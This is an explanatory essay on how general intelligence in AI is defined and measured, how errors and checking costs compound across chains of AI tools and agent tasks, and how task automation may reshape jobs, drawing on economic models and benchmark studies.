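Whisper's only skill is speech recognition, which is one of several parts of auditory processing, so even a perfect transcription program would earn only a small share of those ten points. GPT-5 has full marks in two abilities but none in long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and keep it. A model without this ability has to be told in every conversation that a doctor hates abbreviations, while a secretary who learns it on Monday will still remember it on Friday. The scores only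 go up to GPT-5, so they don't rate 2026 models.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that developers can hide such gaps. A developer can put a long record of earlier work into the model's input to make up for its missing memory, or attach a search program to make up for its poor recall of facts. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", and expect the long input to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would count built-in tools as part of the system, so the two groups could score the same product differently.

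The total also depends on the weights. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage still gets nine points, and asks whether a system that can't retain anything should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They accept that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by amnesia, and they recommend reporting the whole profile. If they multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero. Their scheme seems more useful as a list of weaknesses than as a measure of distance from AGI. They also say the scheme doesn't directly predict automation, because it leaves out specialised know-how and physical skill.

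### A common factor in test scores

Psychologists have an older meaning for general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single factor, which he called g, explains the pattern. The first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences between people's test scores.

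Language models show a similar pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) reports that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a common factor that accounted for 66% of the variation in scores among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. In Krakauer's own analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, a common factor accounted for 90%.

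A strong common factor means that the members of a group that do better on one task also tend to do better on the others. It is not evidence that they can do a wide range of tasks. Suppose that among 20 pocket calculators, the ones that add fastest also multiply and divide fastest. A single factor would explain nearly all the differences between them, but none of them could do anything except arithmetic.

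Krakauer also lists reasons why the figure is inflated for AI. Later models are better than early ones at everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. Developers also train their models on overlapping text and try to raise their scores on the same well-known tests. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term "achievement" to "intelligence" for what they had measured, because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

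The factor may be getting weaker. On four benchmarks, Krakauer found that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those released in the next six months, and 64% among those released after that, when reasoning models arrived. He suggests that models are beginning to specialise, but acknowledges that the last figure comes from only four models, too few to confirm anything. Models that score near the top of a benchmark also differ little in their scores, which could weaken the correlations and cause some of the decline without any specialisation.

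### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but think we can recognise clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

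Their main argument is that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that fairness requires us to judge machines the same way. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego explains that they divide the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, and the second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They hold that leading language models have reached both. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few humans achieve it.

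They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require a body, because we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio. Nor does it require independent goals, since an oracle that only answered questions could be intelligent. They don't count slow learning against a model either, because a chess master who needed ten years to learn is as good a player as one who needed only a year. This last argument depends on defining intelligence as skill. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent, so the example won't persuade anyone who shares his definition.

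*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reported on the article. In the comments, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a big enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence. He thinks we can reasonably infer intelligence from a person's answers because we have good reason to believe that other people produce them in much the same way as we do, even though nobody understands how the brain does it. He thinks we can't infer it from a computer's answers, because what we know about how computers came about and work gives us no such reason. His example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, but it is less clear that it describes language models. Garg and colleagues checked whether their transformer was looking up stored answers and found that it could not have been. If researchers could rule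 out look-up for large models in the same way, the remaining objection would be that a machine's procedure is too unlike ours, and Maudlin would need to explain how similar it has to be.

Another reply is that a model can have many separate skills without general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that each benchmark isolates a narrow skill, so passing many of them doesn't prove the flexibility that the term AGI originally meant. They describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but when there was little evidence, people tended to withhold judgment while the models gave confident answers. This weakness is dangerous in a business that relies on the answers. But the experimenters detected it by observing behaviour, so it is a reason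 to improve the tests rather than to reject behaviour as evidence. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games also make it harder to claim that a model's success never extends to unfamiliar settings.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects to asking whether a machine has human-level intelligence, which it treats as a collection of different abilities. The psychologist Steven Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, though he exempts Spearman's g. Even those who accept the concept disagree about whether machines have achieved it. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, the 2025 update of the grid by Morris and colleagues still placed the best systems at Emerging, one level below Competent AGI.

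### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think both sides rely on the wrong kind of evidence. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it works across a wider range of goals and environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weigh them against each other.

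Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 20 in vision, and another scores 50 and 70. With equal weights, the second system scores higher overall, 60 to 55. If mathematics counts for three quarters of the total, the first scores higher, 72.5 to 55. Neither weighting is the correct one, so nobody can say which system is more intelligent overall.

Human abilities come in familiar combinations. Someone who can explain a legal contract can nearly always count the letters in a word, so if they couldn't, we would doubt their other abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in these combinations. An image program may be excellent at recognising objects and still mistake a strawberry for a poodle. Optical illusions also fool people in ridiculous ways, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence, yet critics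 take the program's mistakes as proof that it understands nothing.

A person who scores high on an IQ test can probably do many other things well, because these abilities tend to go together in humans, but a language model with the same score may not be able to do them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't establish general intelligence, and that a bizarre failure on a few tasks doesn't disprove it.

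They seem right about this, though their argument is weaker against evidence from many different tasks, which Chen and colleagues claim to have. Even if they are right, we can still measure breadth over a chosen set of goals. An employer with a job to fill can list the job's tasks and decide how much each one matters. A bizarre failure may then be decisive. If a model drafts excellent letters but sometimes sends them to the wrong patient, the clinic can't leave it to work alone, whether or not it is generally intelligent.

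## How errors and checking costs build up along a chain of tools

If the coffee roaster's analyst lets each tool's output go straight to the next tool, nobody corrects a mistake on the way. Suppose the transcripts are good enough for the report 95% of the time, the clusters 90%, the regression 90% and the written text 85%. The report is right only if every step succeeds. When failures at different steps are independent, the probability of that is the product of the success rates:

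P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.65

About one report in three is therefore wrong, although no tool fails more than 15% of the time. Longer chains need much more reliable steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Each step would have to fail no more than about once in 950 attempts for the chain to succeed nine times in ten.

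The same rule gives the longest chain that still succeeds with a chosen probability s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is the success rate of each step and H is the number of steps. For an even chance of success, steps that work 99% of the time allow a chain of 69 steps, and steps that work 99.9% of the time allow 693. A gain of less than one percentage point makes the chain ten times as long, so a model that barely improves on short tests may be improving quickly at long work.

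### When the product rule is wrong

Multiplying the tools' success rates can underestimate the chain's success rate because failures often coincide. A noisy recording may spoil both the transcript and the clusters, and then two failures ruin only one report. If the four tools' failures overlap as much as possible, the chain succeeds 85% of the time, the same rate as its weakest tool. If no two tools ever fail on the same report, it succeeds 60% of the time. The four success rates alone don't determine the chain's rate within this range.

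Many errors are also harmless. If half of each tool's errors make no difference to the roaster's decision, the chain gives a usable report 81% of the time. Later steps may also catch earlier errors. If a person or a program notices and fixes 80% of each tool's failures, the figure is 92%. But this works only for errors that someone can see, and many transcription errors are hard to see because the sentence still reads fluently.

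The product can be too high if the success rates come from tests on easier material, such as clean studio recordings.

### Checking only the end of a chain

A firm can have a person check the final result and run the chain again if it is wrong. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) built an economic model of how much human time this takes. In the model, each step takes a person a certain time to do by hand, or a different time to instruct the AI and check one attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, so the expected human time for one AI step is the time to instruct and check one attempt, divided by q. If q is 1/2, for example, the AI needs two attempts on average, which doubles the human time.

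In a chain, nobody looks at the outputs in between. The person checks only the last step, and the AI repeats the whole chain until the result is right. The expected human time is

T = c / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where c is the time it takes to check the last step once.

If each check takes 20 minutes, checking after every one of the analyst's four tools takes an average of 89 minutes per report, while checking only at the end takes 31. Checking only at the end stops saving time when the chain is too long for its success rates. With 100 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, checking every step takes about 35 hours. Checking only the last step takes 56 hours, because the chain almost never gets through all 100 steps without an error. The firm would do best to check after about every twentieth step, which takes less than five hours.

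The model has a surprising consequence, which Demirer and colleagues illustrate with three steps in a row:

| Step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 25 | 0.95 | 26.3 |
| B | 6 | 3.5 | 0.30 | 11.7 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 0.90 | 4.4 |

Taken one at a time, A and B are cheaper by hand and only C is worth giving to the AI. That arrangement costs 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4. If the AI does all three and a person checks only C, the cost is

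4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6

The AI is bad at B, so the chain takes about four attempts. But each attempt takes only 4 units of human time, and nobody has to spend 25 units doing or checking A. Chaining only B and C would not be worthwhile, because the total would be 39.8 units. The firm gives B to the AI because B comes between A, which is slow for people but easy for the AI, and C, which is quick to check.

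The result depends heavily on what the final check can detect. The model assumes that a person who spends 4 units checking C recognises every failure, including one made in A. Demirer and colleagues give the example of a data scientist's report, and assume that checking it takes the same effort whether or not the AI also ran the analysis behind it. This seems too optimistic for many kinds of work. For example, a reader can't tell from a finished report that a transcript lost the word "no". If the person had to check all three steps after every attempt, each check would take 32.5 units and the chain would take 127, far more than doing everything by hand. Demirer and colleagues point out that the basic logic would still hold if each added step required a smaller amount of extra effort.

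The model also assumes that running the AI costs nothing and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the last. If the AI fails on 10% of interviews because they are in a language it can't transcribe, retrying them won't help.

### How the order of steps changes the cost

Two workflows can contain the same steps and gain different amounts from AI. Suppose a workflow has two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that don't:

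| Kind of step | Time by hand | Time to check one AI attempt | AI success rate | Expected time if AI does this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to AI | 8 | 6 | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| Unsuited to AI | 6 | 3.5 | 0.3 | 11.7 |

Even a suited step, on its own, costs slightly less by hand than with the AI. If suited and unsuited steps alternate, every chain of steps given to the AI would include an unsuited one, and no such chain is worth using. A person therefore does all four steps, at a cost of 8 + 6 + 8 + 6 = 28. If the two suited steps are adjacent, the AI can do both with a single check, which costs 6 / (0.7 × 0.7) = 12.2 instead of 16. The total for the same four steps then falls to about 24.2.

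A firm can't always rearrange the work to get this saving. Burnham's *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs* reports the researchers' comparison of lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer prepares material in advance, so several steps can go to an AI together. A tutor's steps are similar, but the tutor has to respond to the student after almost every one.

Better AI can also have little effect for a long time and then a large one. In the earlier example, doing steps B and C by hand costs 14. If AI's success rate is α on C and α¹¹ on B, so that both improve as α rises, the firm uses no AI until α reaches 0.5. From there to about 0.92, it uses AI only for C, and the cost falls slowly to about 10.3. Beyond that, it chains both steps, and the cost falls to 4.5 by the time α reaches 0.99.

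Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks each job includes. In the model, hourly pay rises with the total skill a job needs, so narrower jobs cost less per hour, but handing work to someone else takes time. In one example, three tasks cost 9 in total with three separate workers and 16 if one worker does the first two. When handover time is included, the totals are 18.5 with three workers and 18 with the combined job. AI reduces both the skill some tasks need and the time handovers take. These changes have opposite effects on the breadth of jobs, so the model doesn't predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

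### Tests on data about real work

Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions of the model. For each step, they needed to know whether AI could do it, whether people already use AI for it, and where it comes in the sequence. They treated each task listed in O*NET as a step. To determine whether AI could do a task, they used an earlier study in which human raters judged whether a language model would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. Their data on actual use came from Anthropic's Economic Index, which matches conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, to O*NET tasks.

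O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-5-mini, put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order. They also used the Process Classification Framework of the American Productivity & Quality Center (APQC), in which practitioners have listed, in order, the steps of 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement. The framework has no data on AI, so the researchers copied each step's AI label from the most similar O*NET task. This left only 4% of the steps marked as done with AI, compared with 13% in O*NET.

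| Prediction | O*NET occupations | APQC processes |
|---|---|---|
| Steps done with AI come in unbroken runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in shuffled data | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in shuffled data |
| People are more likely to use AI for a step if they use it for the step next to it | 11 percentage points more likely, or 4 to 6 with controls | Too few comparable steps to test |
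| People use less AI where the steps that suit it are scattered | No detectable effect | AI use lower by 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations for each standard deviation of scatter |

The runs average only 1.45 steps, so at least 55% of them must be a single step, and chains in the model's sense are still rare at best. To test the prediction about neighbours, the researchers compared similar tasks in different occupations. The association shrank by about half when they compared occupations of the same family or tasks of the same detailed type, and AI use two steps away then made no clear difference. To measure scatter, they counted each unbroken run of suitable steps as one piece of work and every other step as its own piece, then divided the number of pieces by the total number of steps. A five-step workflow with two suitable steps scores 0.8 if those steps are adjacent and 1 if they are apart.

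Scatter mattered only in the data with a real order, possibly because GPT-5-mini's orders are too rough to reveal the effect. When the researchers checked those orders, ten differently worded prompts led to the same conclusions, and the method recovered much of the true order in the APQC data and in eight logs of real processes. Still, the strongest evidence that scatter matters comes from a limited set of business processes with labels taken from elsewhere.

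The data also don't show whether anyone let an AI run several steps without checking them. Someone who asks Claude to draft a letter, reads it, and then asks for a summary would count as using AI for two adjacent steps. AI may also suit neighbouring steps because they resemble each other. Demirer and colleagues claim only to have found associations, and their results fit their model but give little reason to prefer it to this simpler explanation.

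### Whether the risk of failure stays constant

The product rule predicts that an AI agent will fail more often as tasks get longer. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measured how long people needed for 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and related fields, and how often AI agents completed them. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fits the results. For each minute that a person would need, the agent has the same chance of failing. Its success rate on a task that takes a person time t is then

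S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent that completes one day's work with a probability of 50% completes two days' work with a probability of 25%.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes. Ord's rule predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate was 15 minutes. The rule predicts 99% success only on tasks shorter than a minute. Ord thought the fit suggested that tasks consist of many steps that must all go right, and that the agents were bad at recovering from mistakes. People did better on long tasks than the rule predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the rule predicts 6% success at twelve hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord warned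 that other collections of tasks might behave differently, and that success might not fall with length on all of them.

In February 2026 Ord changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer analysis that adds a number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant. If k is less than 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, this changes the predictions considerably:

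| Length of task for a person | Success if k = 1 | Success if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |

Long tasks look more likely to succeed and short ones less likely. The predictions for very high reliability are hardly usable, because METR's own curve fits the data about equally well but gives a task length 20 times as long for a 99% success rate.

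Zhao (2026) argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such curves can't show a falling risk, because they mix easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 30% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one, and half the tasks are easy and half are hard. It completes 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. If the risk were constant and the same for all tasks, it would complete only 36% of two-hour tasks, so the risk appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

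Running the agent twice on the same task can help separate the two explanations. In this example, the chance that both runs succeed on a one-hour task is the average of 0.81 and 0.09, or 45%, which is the same as the success rate of one run on a two-hour task. If the risk fell within tasks, two successes on a one-hour task would be as likely as one success on a task longer than two hours. Zhao applied this idea to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the evidence pointed to a rising risk.

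This result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm, including that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. In METR's newer data, it also depends on how the human times were obtained. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its author discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and writing. Its argument about mixed tasks is still a good reason not to treat a falling curve as proof that agents recover from mistakes.

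Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. An agent whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

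### Errors that cause more errors

Sinha and colleagues tracked language models' failures step by step on a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain the failures. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models did the first turn almost perfectly, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

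The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors a model had in its record, the more often it was wrong at turn 100. This may be because a language model learns to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of mistakes probably continues with more of them. The failures are then not independent, so a chain can do worse than the product rule predicts from the accuracy of its early steps.

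Larger models coped better with a long record of earlier answers, but were no better at coping with errors in it. Models trained to reason before they answer were unaffected by the errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting the record helped the other models. This is evidence that errors don't have to accelerate along a chain, since a change in training or in the input can prevent it.

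The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one every 10,000 steps, whereas a spreadsheet would have made none. Sinha and colleagues used the task to isolate one cause of failure, and describe success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

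### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed that a very long chain of unreliable steps can succeed. They used the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, with a third peg to help, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. If each move has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of finishing without an error is practically zero.

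The researchers made a separate call to a language model for every move. The model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but not the rest of the record, and returned the next move and the new position. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning, calls this atomic decomposition and tests it on the same puzzle.

Meyerson and colleagues then added voting. They asked for the same move again and again until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers agree, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right one with probability

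1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one wrong move in a million, so the whole puzzle would succeed about 34% of the time. A lead of four would raise this to 99%. The experiment used OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini, which was more accurate than that, and a lead of three was enough. The system also discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were wrong more often and tended to share the same mistake. It completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error, although one move took 18 rounds of voting.

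In their analysis, the cost of voting on single moves grows only slightly faster than the number of moves. When each call produces several moves, the cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, because a long answer is rarely right from beginning to end. This may explain why Sinha and colleagues, who took majority votes over whole outputs, gained little from voting.

Long chains therefore don't have to fail, but the puzzle suits the method unusually well. The researchers knew in advance what counts as a step and supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. An analyst who has read 40 interviews can't pass on their understanding of them as neatly. Meyerson and colleagues consider finding good steps automatically an open problem.

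Voting also requires a way to tell whether two answers agree. Two calls clearly agree if they name the same disk and peg, but two good paragraphs of a report will be worded differently. Another language model could check whether they mean the same thing, but it would sometimes be wrong too.

Finally, agreement is a useful check only if the right answer is the most common one and errors are mostly independent. If each answer is right 40% of the time and the wrong ones agree, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and a lead of ten only 2%. When noise hides the word "no" in "the patient has no fever", every vote may be for "a fever". Where such errors are likely, a chain needs a check that uses another source, such as a call to the patient. Voting would not help linear regression, because it gives the same answer every time, even when biased data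 make that answer wrong.

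## Whether a job is more than the sum of its tasks

The simplest way to forecast what AI will do to a job is to list the job's tasks and cross off the ones a machine can do. By this method, if machines can do ten of a medical secretary's twenty tasks, half of the job is gone, and when they can do all twenty, the clinic no longer needs a secretary. Many forecasts about AI and employment start from a list like this. They usually measure exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up.

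### What exposure scores measure

The best-known scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and three colleagues. It found that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19% could have half or more affected. The economist Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains that a task is directly exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs to do it by at least half. A secretary whose every task was exposed might therefore still have 20 hours of work in a 40-hour week. *GPTs are GPTs* was clear about this, but many readers take "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of the job will disappear.

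Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, had already found that most jobs mix tasks that are suitable for machine learning with tasks that are not. Online workers rated 2,069 work activities from 1 to 5 against 23 statements about what the machine learning of the time could do. The researchers then matched the ratings to about 18,000 O*NET tasks. Massage therapists scored lowest, at 2.78, and concierges highest, at 3.90.

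Occupations differed much less than tasks did. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 0.11 for occupations and 0.31 for tasks. If someone had dealt the tasks out at random, twenty to an occupation, the occupation averages would still have had a standard deviation of about 0.07. An occupation's average is therefore a poor guide to what is in it. (The paper also gives a standard deviation of 0.596 within occupations. That figure must come from a different calculation, because tasks can't vary more within occupations, on average, than they do overall.)

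Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that machine learning could fully automate few if any jobs, and that firms would have to regroup tasks to benefit from it. Their scores predate today's language models and leave out cost, law and custom, so they are not a guide to what AI can do now.

Eloundou and colleagues counted all tasks equally, or counted core tasks double. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, a later paper by Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), improves on this by weighting each task by how often people do it. The median occupation has 19 tasks, but the top three account for about 31% of the work on average. Tasks exposed to software built on language models make up about 52% of the national wage bill but only 42% of employment, because exposed work tends to be better paid. O*NET doesn't record how long a task takes, so the main estimates assume that every occurrence takes equally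 long. For a secretary, answering the phone once an hour therefore counts eight times as much as writing a daily report that takes all afternoon.

Even with better weights, adding up exposed tasks makes sense only if automating one task leaves the others unchanged. Two jobs that lost similar tasks should then fare alike, but *Whose job is safe from AI?* (Harford, 2025) reports a case where they didn't. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both spent much of their time on arithmetic, compiling tables and spotting discrepancies until computers took over this work. David Autor and Neil Thompson found that accounting clerks' wages then rose while inventory clerks' wages fell.

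Gans explains their reasoning in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. If software does the routine bookkeeping, an accounting clerk is left with exceptions and problem-solving, which fewer people can do. If software does the most demanding part of a job, more people can do the rest. Wages and employment can move in opposite directions, because a job that becomes harder may pay more and employ fewer people.

### When the remaining tasks become more valuable

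In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because of one faulty rubber seal, called an O-ring. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seal to describe how one bad step can ruin a whole product. Autor later applied the idea to automation, saying that making some steps cheaper or more reliable "increases the value of the remaining human links in the production chain" (quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work*, 2022).

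Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, turn this into a model of one worker's job. The job has n tasks, and output is the product of their qualities, much as a chain's success rate is the product of its steps' success rates. The worker has h hours. A task that gets hₛ hours has quality a × hₛ, where a is the worker's productivity. A machine does a task at a fixed quality θ, and the worker divides the freed time among the tasks that remain. With k tasks automated, output is

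Q = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a worker has 40 hours for four tasks, and spending ten hours on a task gives a quality of 1. The machine's quality is 0.8.

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 1.33 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 20 | 2 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 2.05 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.41 |

Output rises even though the machine does its tasks less well than the worker did, because the worker does the remaining tasks better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. They predict that labour income can rise when only some tasks are automated, and that when tasks depend on each other, adding up the tasks exposed to automation overstates how much work people will lose. They also expect firms to adopt tools in batches, because automating one task changes the gain from automating another.

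These results depend on every task being essential and on quality rising in proportion to time. A secretary given twice as long to book an appointment won't book it twice as well, though a negotiator given twice as long to prepare may do much better. *Automation Enables Specialization* tested a version of the idea in a supermarket, where cashiers alternated between their usual job and scanning purchases without collecting payment. They scanned over 10% faster when they only had to scan. This is good evidence that relieving people of one task improves their work on another, but the effect is small compared with the doublings in the table.

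The gains also don't go to everyone. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann model workers whose skill varies from task to task. When a machine takes over typing, a secretary who is good on the telephone becomes more valuable, while one who types fast but handles calls poorly becomes less valuable.

The table leaves out wages and the price of machines, which matter most for the last task. Going by output alone, a firm should automate the fourth and last task only when the machine is as good as a person who spends all 40 hours on it. But automating that task also saves the whole wage. In Imas's example, a firm can invest $10 million to automate one task. It still has to employ someone afterward unless that task is the last of the job's twenty. Jobs with few tasks are therefore in more danger than their exposure scores indicate. Imas would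 worry more about long-haul truck drivers, whose work is mostly driving, than about management consultants, who are more exposed but whose work has at least seven or eight connected parts.

A reader commented below the essay that workers in a job with many connected tasks could therefore become steadily more valuable as tools improve, and then lose the job almost overnight when only one task is left to automate.

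### What it costs to split a job

Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that jobs survive when they are costly to split. In their model, a job has two tasks. AI can help a person who still does both, or the firm can split the job, giving one task to AI and leaving the other to the person. In a weak bundle, splitting the job costs little, so AI takes over its task and the job shrinks. Workers then lose out if customers don't buy much more of the product. In a strong bundle, the tasks can't be reassigned separately, so AI improves the work and the person keeps the job.

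Suppose a helpline gets 100 calls a day and a person needs six minutes for each, or 600 minutes in total. A program can handle 70 of the calls alone. The other 30 turn out to be difficult halfway through, so a person has to take over and find out what has happened so far. If catching up adds one minute to the usual six, people spend 30 × 7 = 210 minutes a day on calls. If it adds 14 minutes, they spend 30 × 20 = 600, and the program saves no time. The job is a weak bundle in the first case and a strong bundle in the second, even though the program is equally good in both.

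In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains why splitting a job between AI and people can be expensive. On a helpline, nobody knows in advance which calls will be difficult. He cites a customer service firm in Hangzhou that has used its own AI model for two years and still needs people, partly because, according to a manager there, constantly switching between the two would cost too much. Splitting is also expensive when doing one task improves another, or when nobody can tell whose contribution caused a failure. If AI drafts an audit and an accountant signs it, the bank that relied on it will want someone to hold responsible.

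Garicano mainly compares accountants with bookkeeping clerks. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% chance that computers would take over the work of accountants and auditors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts 1.6 million accountants and auditors and projects that their number will grow 5% through 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks will fall 6%. Garicano's explanation is that recording transactions is easy to separate from other tasks, while interpreting tax law for a client and taking legal responsibility for an audit are not. This is plausible, but the projections may be wrong.

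Travel agents show both effects. Their employment is more than 60% below its dot-com peak, but average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano thinks booking was the weak part of the job and the remaining agents moved on to more valuable work. The average would also have risen if the lowest-paid agents had simply left, so the figures don't measure how much any one agent gained.

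A theory of bundles is useful for forecasting only if someone can measure the cost of splitting a job before the job disappears. Otherwise, forecasters can call a bundle strong or weak only after seeing whether the job survived. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk Garicano gave in July 2026, there is little good research on which bundles will survive.

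### Learning one task by doing another

Trammell's *Workflows and Automation* assumes that doing a task makes a worker better at related ones. It predicts that automating the first few tasks in a related group will have little or no effect on output, and that automating the rest will have a larger effect.

Suppose the coffee roaster's analyst spends ten hours reading interviews and ten hours writing the report. A program could summarise the interviews, but an analyst who hadn't read them would need 22 hours to write the report, so the analyst keeps reading them and the program saves no time. If a second program can write the report, the analyst no longer needs to read the interviews, and the two programs together save all 20 hours. Trammell expects a still larger effect if machines also learn by doing and can cover a wider range of tasks than any one person.

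This differs from the O-ring model, where automating the first task can already raise output considerably. Both could be right about different jobs. A cashier probably learns nothing about scanning from taking payment, so a supermarket loses little by separating the two tasks. But an analyst learns what to write by reading the interviews.

### Knowledge and liability

Some jobs seem to need a person because they depend on knowledge that nobody can write down. The expert systems of the 1980s failed because they lacked this knowledge, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that machine learning can infer it from examples, so it protects jobs less than it used to.

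Garicano describes a different kind of knowledge, which people could state but choose to keep to themselves. A supplier may tell only a manager it trusts how much delay it can really tolerate, because the information would weaken its position in a negotiation. Managers also settle questions that no contract covers, such as who goes first when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day. People accept these decisions partly because they can hold the manager responsible. A firm can fire a manager and a client can sue one, but they can't do either to an AI.

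This argument assumes that the law and other institutions stay roughly as they are. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire such standing, though the registries, licences and courts that support human managers took centuries to build. Liability also does not necessarily protect everyone in an occupation. A firm whose audit needs a signature still needs an accountant, but one accountant may be able to check and sign the work that five used to do.

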